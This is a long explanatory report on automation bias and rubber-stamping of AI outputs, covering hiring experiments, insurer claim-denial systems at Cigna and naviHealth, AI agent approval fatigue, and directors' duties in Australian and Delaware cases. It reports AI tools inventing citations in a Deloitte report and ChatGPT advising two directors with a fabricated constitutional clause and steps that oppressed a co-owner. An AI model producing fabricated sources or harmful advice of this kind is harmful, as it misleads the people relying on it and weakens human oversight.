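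No single choice in this experiment was a mistake, and in many real shortlists, too, several candidates are about equally good. A manager who interviews two white men and one Black man from four equal candidates has done nothing a colleague could object to. The discrimination appears only over hundreds of such choices, as with the lower approval rate for self-employed borrowers at the electrician's bank. So a reviewer who considers each file carefully may still pass the discrimination on.

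Distrusting the AI gave people only limited protection against its bias. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, choices barely changed when the bias matched common racial stereotypes, but shifted by about 49 points on average when it ran against them. These comparisons come from an exploratory analysis and need further testing. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) similarly notes that the 90% figure shows some people evidently noticed a severe bias, since they didn't follow it every time, but that noticing it was not enough to cancel its effect.

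### Wrong answers from a chatbot

In both hiring experiments, recommendations or grades appeared on the screen automatically, whereas a manager with a chatbot has to decide whether to ask it anything. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on this choice, with 1,372 participants. They answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten.

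Some participants worked alone, and others could consult an AI assistant. Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to make the assistant correct on some questions and wrong on others. People consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, people with access to the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when the assistant was correct, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The 15-point drop measures harm because it reflects right answers that people would have given by themselves.

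Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and keeps control of the rest. People surrendered more if they trusted AI more, enjoyed hard thinking less or scored lower on a measure of reasoning ability. Paying participants for each correct answer and telling them how they had done improved their results, but the pattern persisted, as it did under time pressure.

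The same two figures show why consulting the assistant can be reasonable. If it is right with probability *p*, accuracy changes by an average of 25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) points, which is positive whenever *p* exceeds 37.5%. So an assistant that was wrong more often than right could still have improved these participants' accuracy on average, provided they kept treating it the same way. "Surrender" is a fair name for what people did on the questions where the assistant was wrong, but the same habit helped them on the questions where it was right.

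Wharton Executive Education (2026) tells managers that this research has significant implications for them. But puzzles with one right answer are quite different from deciding whether to lend money. An older experiment is closer to management work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues asked consultants at Boston Consulting Group which of a company's brands its chief executive should invest in. The spreadsheet was misleading unless read together with interview notes. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the right answer, and those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to do so. Today's models might well solve that case, but consultants would be just as tempted to accept a fluent answer on harder cases that the models get wrong.

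### Why people defer

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, and most of the experiments above measure their combined result without separating them.

Anchoring is the tendency for a number seen early to pull later judgments towards it. Suppose the loan officer would have put the electrician's risk of default at 5% if she had read his records without seeing a score. Instead, she sees the model's 11% first, reads the records for reasons to adjust it, and settles on 9%. She has thought for herself and disagreed with the model, but she still refuses the loan because the limit is 8%.

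An answer on the screen also gives people less reason to look for evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by giving students a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always correct, and some also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. On the few occasions when the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The researchers called the first kind of failure an error of omission and the second an error of commission.

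The usual definition of automation bias covers both following wrong advice and omissions, where people miss a problem that the system failed to flag. Omissions, such as missing a forged payslip, are harder for a bank to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts staff to check.

Later research also considered reviewers' motivation to check the AI's advice. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua, who also worked on the consulting experiment, hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each, and varied the quality of the AI that advised them. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, spent less time on the résumés, and were more likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically. Those with the worse AI stayed alert and gradually learned when to discount its advice. A bank that buys a better model may therefore find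 that its loan officers become less attentive, which could offset the benefit of the better model.

Confidence then makes an error harder to correct. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, using the assistant made people more confident even when it had led them to a wrong answer. A loan officer who feels sure about the electrician has no reason to reopen his file. These mechanisms could plausibly reinforce each other. The score would shape how she reads the records, so she would look for less evidence, find nothing that contradicts the score, and take that as confirmation. None of these experiments followed that whole sequence.

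Some deference to AI can be explained without bias. Suppose the model is right about 95% of applicants and a loan officer, working alone, is right about 80%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree about whether to lend, one of them must be right. The chance that the model is right and she is wrong is 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%, and the chance of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.80, or 4%. So the model is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements, or about 83%. Unless she has information that the model lacks, she does best to defer to it.

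The calculation fails when the model is much less accurate on some kinds of file than its 95% average. If it is right about only 60% of self-employed people whose income was interrupted, the same calculation gives it a 27% chance of being right when she disagrees, so she should trust her own judgment. She can reasonably defer to the model on most of her files, but it would be a mistake to do so on the electrician's. She needs to know which kind of file she is reading, and she can't learn that from the model's overall accuracy.

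### When people override good advice

The professionals in the JRC's experiment made the opposite error. They rejected the AI's advice when they would have done better to follow it, even if the AI was discriminatory. Gaudeul and colleagues' full report compares the applicants the professionals chose with those the AI recommended.

| Group and AI | Result of the professionals' choices | Result if they had followed the AI |
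|---|---|---|
| Bankers, generic AI (repayment on a loan of 100) | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Bankers, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Recruiters, generic AI (sums completed) | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Recruiters, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Without any AI, bankers got back 109.1 and recruiters' choices completed 59.1 sums, which was no better than choosing at random. The table probably overstates the AI's lead. The researchers trained the AI on the same applicants the professionals later saw and did not test it on a separate group, so its lead might shrink with new applicants. Its lead was also larger when it used gender and nationality, so discriminatory advice was more profitable for the bankers and recruiters in this experiment.

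Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine, rather than automation bias. In interviews afterwards, participants said they were better than AI at judging individual cases and soft qualities such as how someone comes across. That may be true in their jobs, but the experiment gave them no chance to show it, because they and the generic AI saw the same six facts about each applicant. Participants could not find out more, as the electrician's loan officer can by telephoning him and learning about the wrist.

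Extra information doesn't guarantee better overrides, though. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a computer-scored test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could overrule the test's recommendation and, unlike the JRC's participants, had access to real applicants. After the companies introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. How long someone stays is only one sign of a good hire, and the test was much simpler than current AI. But the managers were filling real vacancies, and on average their exceptions look more like mistakes or favouritism than insight.

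Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This is a small but real loss. It appeared in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, looked more promising. Combining the two tended to improve results where people outperformed the AI and worsen them where the AI outperformed people.

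These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved the language models that managers use now. With better models, adding a person would make results worse on more tasks, unless people also became better at knowing when to defer. This weakens one argument for requiring human decision-makers, which is that they make decisions more accurate. It doesn't weaken the argument from responsibility, because a model that is right more often than a loan officer still cannot be held accountable to the electrician for refusing him.

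### Would accountable professionals do better?

Most of these participants had little to lose, since they faced no lawsuits or complaints from applicants. The evidence that professional experience removes the problem is poor. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that previous hiring experience changed how people responded to the biased recommendations. In Dell'Acqua's study, accuracy fell when recruiters had better AI, and the more experienced recruiters accounted for the drop. The professionals in the JRC's study resisted the AI's advice whether it was good or bad.

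Accountability has a better record, at least when people are accountable for how well they do the task. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used their flight task again and found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. This differs from a bank holding its loan officers to account for the number of files they clear. The JRC's interviews also show that people can feel accountable to their employer rather than to the applicant. Participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness.

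Another difference is that errors may be rarer in real work, which could make real reviewers do worse than people in experiments. Researchers plant many errors so that they have enough to measure. A loan officer may see dozens of sound recommendations for every bad one, and it's hard to stay alert for something that rarely happens. But she knows the work, can ask questions and uses the same model every day, so she could learn what mistakes it tends to make.

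The experiments therefore establish that the effect exists, but they are much weaker evidence of its size in any given company. Walter (2023) cited earlier findings of this kind, including an online experiment in which people could neither identify wrong algorithmic recommendations nor improve on them. He argued from these findings that companies and regulators should use people to monitor AI only where someone has shown that human monitors prevent harm in that setting. This standard is demanding, but the JRC's results support it, because few people would have predicted that paid bankers with a useful AI would do no better than bankers without one.

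Such proof is hard for outside researchers to get. Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on Wilson's study, told the University of Washington that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" because the data is sensitive. People inside the organizations often lack proof too. The JRC's participants complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well. Similarly, a loan officer never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

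## What has rubber-stamping looked like in real companies?

Companies rarely publish how long their reviewers spend on a case, so most of what outsiders know about rubber-stamping comes from leaked documents, former employees and lawsuits. The two best-documented examples are from American health insurance. In both, a doctor officially made every decision to refuse payment, and the insurer denies that a computer made it.

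### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test because his bones hurt. The test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D, as his own doctor had suspected. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, a staff doctor who reviews claims, had signed the refusal letter. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum, a news service, reported that the same medical director had refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

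She had used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna had listed the illnesses for which it considered each test or treatment acceptable. If a claim paired a test or treatment with an illness not listed for it, the software marked the claim for refusal and sent it to a medical director, who signed such refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. PxDx matched codes against a list and was far simpler than the model that scored the electrician, so rubber-stamping does not depend on advanced AI.

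According to internal records that the reporters saw, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, so only a small share of the claims could have had a careful review. In that time, doctors could have given five minutes each to 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total, if they had spent no time on the rest. Five minutes for every claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full-time for the two months.

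Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct codes. It said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happened after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

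Cigna has not admitted to rubber-stamping. The totals come from its internal records, and the description of how doctors worked comes from former employees, several of them anonymous. The most important witness, who gave his name, was Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system. He said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx claims. He defended this, saying that the list was meant to catch claims Cigna had a right to refuse and that checking each one by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

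Cigna had a financial reason not to hire them. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so insurers often found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. Its officials expected this to produce about 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If a proper review had cost even $200, Cigna would have spent almost $3.6 million to save $2.4 million, so the plan made financial sense only if the doctors did next to no reviewing.

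Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% of them to do so. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor, who unlike the first had apparently looked at his records, still upheld the refusal because they showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. This was a silly result, since van Terheyden could hardly have documented a deficiency without a test. An independent doctor overturned the decision seven months after the test.

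Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that if doctors were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output, they would find it difficult to comply with state law. The regulator did not say that they had done so. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) lists the case among 2026's important disputes. The case was still pending in autumn 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

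### How naviHealth's estimate became a target

NaviHealth manages patients' care after hospital stays on behalf of insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought it in 2020. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, drew on internal documents and interviews with former staff to trace how the company used a tool called nH Predict.

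A case manager, often a trained therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and abilities, such as whether he can eat with a spoon. The tool compares him with six million earlier patients and estimates how long he will need in a nursing home. For one man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, it estimated 17 days. The case manager gathers the patient's medical records and either presses for more time or recommends that the insurer stop paying. A medical director then makes the final decision.

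On paper, two qualified people review the estimate before it affects the patient. But naviHealth told its frontline staff to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the predicted date. It also measured case managers by how closely their patients' stays matched the tool's estimates. The target was a difference of less than 3% in total days for 2022 and less than 1% for 2023.

One case manager told STAT about a caseload of 27 patients. If the tool had estimated 17 days for each, the total would have been 459 days, and a 1% target would have allowed about four and a half extra days across the whole caseload. A single patient who needed another week would have exceeded that allowance, unless others went home early. The tool's estimates were averages over similar patients, so some people were bound to need longer through nobody's fault.

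Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said naviHealth fired her for missing goals, including this target, and for filing documents late. Case managers who did ask for more time often didn't get it. In 2021 staff complained that one medical director kept overturning their recommendations to continue care. Some of the disputed denials were for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the medical director "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

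That remark is the closest thing to direct evidence of rubber-stamping at naviHealth, and it concerns one doctor. A senior manager told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its medical directors to read every document in a case. There is no figure for naviHealth comparable to Cigna's 1.2 seconds. The former employees also describe a different failure, in which naviHealth's case managers assessed their patients and sometimes disagreed with the tool, but had no effective way to act on their disagreement. At Cigna, nobody seems to have assessed the PxDx claims before refusing them.

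UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide to help families and nursing homes plan care, and that medical directors base refusals of coverage on Medicare's criteria, "not a tool or a performance goal". A naviHealth spokesperson did not dispute that the 1% target existed, but said that it was one of several measures, that it drew on company-wide data, and that managers did not apply it to an individual patient's care. In the documents, the target is for case managers, so medical directors may have felt no pressure from it.

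In one case, a naviHealth medical director cited the tool's estimate in concluding that a patient no longer qualified for coverage. The tool had estimated in 2019 that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative", but that finding was about her coverage and did not address how carefully the doctor had read her file. Security Health Plan was a naviHealth client, and UnitedHealth did not own naviHealth at the time.

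### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, and others later joined them. According to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, they alleged that the company used nH Predict to override doctors even though it knew the tool had a 90% error rate. NaviHealth replied that the lawsuit had no merit.

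The 90% is the share of appealed denials that patients allegedly won, but news reports and social media posts have often repeated it as though it came from a test of the tool. The complaint also says that patients appealed only about 0.2% of denials. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. A high reversal rate is still a bad sign, because it suggests that the first decision was poor in most of the cases that anyone checked. New medical evidence may account for some of the reversals.

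In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law barred most of the families' claims, but he let two proceed, The Minnesota Star Tribune reported in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). Both depend on the insurance documents, under which "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In the Uber and SCHUFA cases, courts asked who really decided under data protection law, and here much the same question arises under a contract. UnitedHealth can probably show that a physician signed each denial. The harder issue is whether a physician who signs without assessing the case has made a decision.

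The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) shows what evidence may help to answer it. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. The company must also hand over documents about how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict. If medical directors had targets like those of the case managers, the documents should show it. The court expressly postponed deciding whether the company used the tool to make coverage decisions.

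In September 2026 UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denied the central allegations and noted that the court had not certified the case as a class action, so the families do not yet represent other patients. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the families until 31 December to request certification and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. These dates may slip, since the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September postponed the deadline for the families' expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose further changes. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists another scheduling order on 18 September.

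### A consultancy report with invented sources

Weak review can also happen without a long queue of cases. In 2025 Deloitte Australia, a consultancy, wrote a report for the Australian government about a computer system used to penalise welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic work that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte would repay part of its A$440,000 fee, and that a revised version disclosed the use of generative AI.

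Deloitte acknowledged that some references were wrong, but not that AI had invented them or that nobody had checked the draft. Someone may have examined the report's argument carefully, but anyone who had searched for the missing works would have found the problem in minutes. The government department had also accepted and published the report, so people in two organisations had approved it before Rudge read the footnotes. A board that receives a management paper drafted with AI is in a similar position to the department, but has no outside reader like Rudge to check the references.

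### When users approve 93% of requests

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, have made approval a routine part of office work. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, normally asks the user's permission before it changes a file or runs a command. Anthropic reported in a March 2026 engineering article, *Claude Code auto mode*, that users approve 93% of these requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. This position paper draws on other people's research and does not measure how common approval fatigue is.

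The 93% approval rate alone does not show that users have stopped paying attention. Suppose two programmers each receive 1,000 requests, of which 50 would do damage, and each approves 930. One reads them carefully, and her 70 refusals include 48 of the damaging requests. The other refuses 70 at random, which would stop about three or four of the damaging ones. To tell the two apart, their employer would have to know which requests were damaging and how many of those each programmer approved.

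One would also expect a high approval rate if the agent mostly does as it is told. A programmer who asks it to fix a bug will usually want it to open the relevant file. She also may not rely on permission requests to catch mistakes, because she can read the finished code and undo it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, another article from 2026, Anthropic found that experienced users let Claude Code work without asking permission in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%. Some of them seem to have switched from approving each step to monitoring the work, though these figures don't show whether they caught more mistakes.

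At Cigna, the time per claim is much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than an approval rate would be, because the doctors could not have read 300,000 files in 100 hours.

### Why people sign

The simplest cause is case volume, which companies largely choose. Cigna built PxDx to avoid needing more doctors. At naviHealth, the case manager with 27 patients had up to 40 in one week and said it was impossible to do everything properly for each. The supervisor who answered the complaints about the medical director said some poor decisions were inevitable with so many complicated cases.

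Performance targets can make rubber-stamping worse in different ways. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases, which rewarded them for not opening files. NaviHealth's target applied to the result of the review, so a case manager with only five patients and all day to assess them would still have missed it by concluding that the patients needed more time in care. Hiring more staff might have solved much of Cigna's problem but would have done less for naviHealth's.

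Reviewers also had reason to side with the computer when in doubt, because disagreeing with it brought them more work and scrutiny. At Cigna, a doctor could refuse 50 claims with a few clicks, but paying one of them would have meant opening a file. NaviHealth's managers questioned staff who repeatedly sought exceptions and asked whether they needed retraining. If a case manager won extra days for a patient who didn't need them, the mistake appeared in her figures. But when she recommended ending payment too soon, the patient bore the consequences, and the company heard about it only if somebody appealed. Even then, according to former case managers, supervisors asked why the patient hadn't been ready to leave.

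Spreading a decision over several people makes it easier for each of them to accept. Lynch told angry families that she was only a messenger, because a medical director made the final decision. The medical director worked from a case manager's file that already contained an estimate. UnitedHealth says the tool doesn't decide anything. A former Cigna official who had helped devise PxDx recalled that he and his colleagues thought it might be in "a legal gray zone", but sent it to the legal department, which approved it. Each of these people could point to someone else who had checked, or would check. Gaube and colleagues found the same risk when they analysed a hiring system with two overseers.

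### The moral crumple zone

M. C. Elish, an anthropologist, described what can happen to the last person in such a chain in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over a system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to believe it was closed. Much of the blame fell on them, although the plant's designers had given them a misleading light.

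Lynch's account of her work fits this description well. Patients' relatives screamed at her about decisions she had no power to make, which were based on an estimate she had not produced. She lost her job partly because her patients stayed too long.

Cigna's medical directors are a less clear case. Their names were on the refusals, so van Terheyden suspected the doctor who signed his had been careless. The directors hadn't designed PxDx or decided how many doctors to employ. But they were senior professionals with a duty to use their judgment, and nothing in ProPublica's account suggests they were unable to object or refuse to sign. They had more control than an operator with a misleading light, so they deserve some of the blame, along with the executives who planned for reviews that took no time.

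The companies have not managed to shift the blame to their staff in court. The families in Minnesota are suing UnitedHealth and its subsidiaries, but not any medical directors. Even so, UnitedHealth's main defence is that its medical directors made the decisions. If that defence succeeds, the doctors' signatures will have protected the company, whether or not the doctors had the time and freedom to decide differently.

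## What must directors judge for themselves when they use AI?

Company law lets directors rely, within limits, on papers that other people write. Directors owe the company a legal duty to act with reasonable care, which includes becoming informed before they decide. In March 2026 an Australian judge discussed what this duty means for directors who use AI to get through their papers, although none of the directors in that case could have used AI this way.

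### The Star casino case

Star Entertainment Group ran casinos in Sydney and Queensland. Its largest "junket", a business that brings in high-spending gamblers, was Suncity. Star's turnover from Suncity reached about A$5.9 billion in the 2019 financial year, according to *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), a press release from ASIC, Australia's companies regulator. ASIC alleged that Star kept dealing with Suncity despite reports of criminal links. Star also let customers pay for gambling with China UnionPay cards, which the card company prohibited, and misled its bank about it.

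ASIC sued 11 directors and executives for breaching their duty of care, and two of the executives admitted breaches before the trial. In *ASIC v Bekier*, Justice Michael Lee found that the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had also breached their duty, partly by failing to tell the board about serious risks. He dismissed the claims against all seven non-executive directors, who did not manage the business. In June he ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and Martin A$400,000, and banned them from managing companies for six and seven years. Both have appealed, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026).

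According to Clayton Utz's *The role of AI in corporate governance*, part of the non-executives' defence was that nobody could reasonably expect them to review hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when critical papers arrived minutes before it began. Lee criticised this argument. The judgment's official summary, which appears in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment)*, states that boards must control the information they receive and that directors cannot plead that they could not cope with its volume.

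Lee did accept that board papers have become absurdly long. In a passage quoted in *AI and board reporting*, an article from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, he wrote that what was once "a modest bundle of papers" now resembles "an electronic publishing project". The papers contain layers of summaries, followed by appendices. Directors read what looks central, skim the rest and assume that someone would have highlighted anything alarming. Managers have their own reason to include everything, because if they mention a risk in an appendix, they can later say that the board knew.

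AI is an obvious way to cope with such papers, and Lee thought it would be "jejune to deny" that many directors already use it informally. Mark Neely's *AI in the boardroom: what Australian courts are telling directors* (2026) quotes Lee's objection to the "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-generated summaries without any agreed policy. Lee did not object to the use of AI in itself, but wanted boards to discuss it openly and adopt a policy on it. He wrote that the duty of care remains personal and "requires informed human judgment", as quoted by the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2026).

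Lee's remarks about AI do not seem to have been necessary to the decision, since the events in the case happened before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Such remarks, known as obiter dicta, do not bind later courts. Maddocks, another law firm, likewise treats Lee's remarks as general observations. They may still influence other judges. In a lecture, *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, endorsed Lee's call for controlled and transparent use of AI.

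The non-executives escaped liability mainly through ignorance. Lee found that they would not have known of Bekier's and Martin's failings, according to AAP's *Warning to boards as ex-Star boss raked over the coals*, a news agency report. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Star decision* (2026) explains that ASIC had also made its own task harder by accusing the executives of keeping information from the board and the board of missing red flags in the information it did get.

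Other directors should not take much comfort from this. In his later ruling, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* (2026), Lee linked the non-executives' success to the way ASIC had framed its case. He added that clearing them did not involve "any endorsement" of how the board had worked. The evidence had generally not shown vigilant directors with enquiring minds.

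Lee returned to the subject in an August lecture, *All the Right Notes* (2026). He said Star's directors had plenty of information but had difficulty staying focused on what mattered. He distinguished information, which machines can gather and arrange, from judgment, which includes understanding "which facts really matter".

A summary doesn't fall clearly on either side of this line. Condensing 600 pages into two requires choosing which facts matter. If an AI tool leaves out the paragraph about Suncity, it has done part of what Lee calls judgment, although no director asked it to decide anything. A manager who writes a summary makes the same kind of choice, but the directors can question her about what she left out, and if she hid something important, a court can hold her responsible, as it did with Martin.

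### Two directors who took ChatGPT's advice

ChatGPT played a real part in *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, which the New South Wales Supreme Court decided in July 2026. Lanmar, a defence consulting firm with about 40 employees, had three directors, who each controlled a third of the shares. Two of them, Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor, were unhappy with the work of the third, Drew Landes, and described him in text messages as "a complete dud".

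The two directors asked ChatGPT what to do. Cole and Cooper's *When artificial intelligence and the law collide* describes its answer, a plan titled "HR problem resolution". The plan treated Landes as an employee, although he was a director and part-owner. Some of its steps, such as diverting business to companies that did not include Landes, could have put the two men in breach of their own duties. According to Neely, it also cited a clause of Lanmar's constitution that did not exist. Over the following months the two directors hired staff without Landes, shut him out of a large defence tender and told the company's bankers not to speak to him.

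Justice Black found that this was oppression, meaning commercially unfair treatment of a shareholder, and wrote that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser". He appointed a receiver to sell all of Lanmar's shares, so the two men who had tried to push out a colleague will lose their stakes too.

The two directors lost because they had excluded Landes without offering to buy his shares on reasonable terms, not because they had consulted ChatGPT. They would presumably have lost if a friend had suggested the same plan. Cole and Cooper call the treatment of Landes as an employee the "ultimate catalyst" for the whole dispute. That seems too strong, because the two men had agreed before consulting ChatGPT that he needed to go. Cole and Cooper argue more persuasively that a lawyer could have told the directors what a reasonable offer looked like, and that such an offer might have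 cured the oppression.

Neither the judge in the Star case nor the judge in the Lanmar case had to decide whether a director who relies on an AI summary has taken reasonable care. The Star case includes general advice about AI, although no AI was involved in the dispute. The Lanmar case did involve AI, but it was decided on fairness to a shareholder.

### Informed decisions in Delaware

Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts apply the business judgment rule. Under this rule, judges do not second-guess a business decision if the directors were informed, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. Shareholders can try to overcome the rule by showing that the directors were grossly negligent in informing themselves.

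Shareholders successfully sued the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom, its chief executive, had arranged to sell the company for $55 a share, when the shares had been trading at about $38. He described the deal to the board in a 20-minute talk, and the directors approved it after a meeting of about two hours. They had not read the merger agreement or seen any study of the company's value, and they did not know that Van Gorkom had proposed the $55 himself. Delaware's Supreme Court held by three votes to two that the directors had been grossly negligent, even though they were experienced and the sale price was far above the market price.

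The directors said they had relied on Van Gorkom and on the finance chief. Delaware's company statute protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on information that officers, employees and board committees present. It also protects reliance on outsiders such as bankers, if the company chose them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the matter is within their professional or expert competence. The court did not accept Van Gorkom's talk as a protected report, because he had not informed himself either.

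This right to rely does not fit AI tools well. An AI tool is not an officer, an employee or any other kind of person, has no professional licence to lose, and cannot be sued for a careless opinion. If the finance director has an AI tool draft a report, checks it and presents it as her own, the other directors can rely on her in the usual way. But if one of them pastes the same figures into a chatbot himself, no officer or expert has presented anything, and the statute probably does not protect him. He could argue that the output is a company record, but that term normally means things like accounts and minutes. Without the statute's protection, he has to show that he was well informed, but he hasn't necessarily been negligent.

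Bell finds the same difficulty in Australian law. Australian courts presume that a director's reliance on an employee, professional adviser, fellow director or board committee was reasonable, but only if the director first independently assessed what they said. Bell asks how anyone could do this when nobody knows what data an AI system used or how it reached its answer. He thinks an expert may use AI, but the director may then need grounds to believe that the expert is competent at using it. Directors cannot delegate their powers to an AI tool, because the statute lets them delegate only to a person. Bell suggests that boards require managers to disclose when and how they used AI in a paper, and what they verified.

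Directors in Delaware rarely have to pay damages for carelessness alone. The year after *Van Gorkom*, the state began letting companies exempt their directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care, and most large companies have done so. A director who approves a merger after reading only a chatbot's summary might therefore be criticized in court but owe no damages, unless he acted in bad faith.

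Chatbot records can be more candid than board minutes, and a recent Delaware contract case suggests that they can be evidence of bad faith or a hidden motive. Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million and promised another $250 million if the studio met revenue targets. According to Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You*, the studio's leaders were to stay in control unless Krafton had cause to dismiss them. eDiscovery Today's *ChatGPT's Recommendations Key in Defendant's Strategy to Take Over Plaintiff Company* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Vice Chancellor Lori Will found that Krafton had "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations" in removing them. She reinstated the studio's chief executive. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO's Bot Debacle* (2026) explains that conversations between Krafton's chief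 executive and ChatGPT helped to show that the official reasons for the dismissals were a pretext.

### When AI filters the warnings

Directors must also watch what the company does between their decisions. *Caremark* (1996) concerned a healthcare company that had made illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Delaware's Court of Chancery said directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting such problems to them. Under later rulings, shareholders can win by showing either that the directors made no attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it or ignored its warnings.

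Both count as bad faith, which is hard to prove. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a claim proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the shareholder's complaint, the board had no system at all for monitoring food safety.

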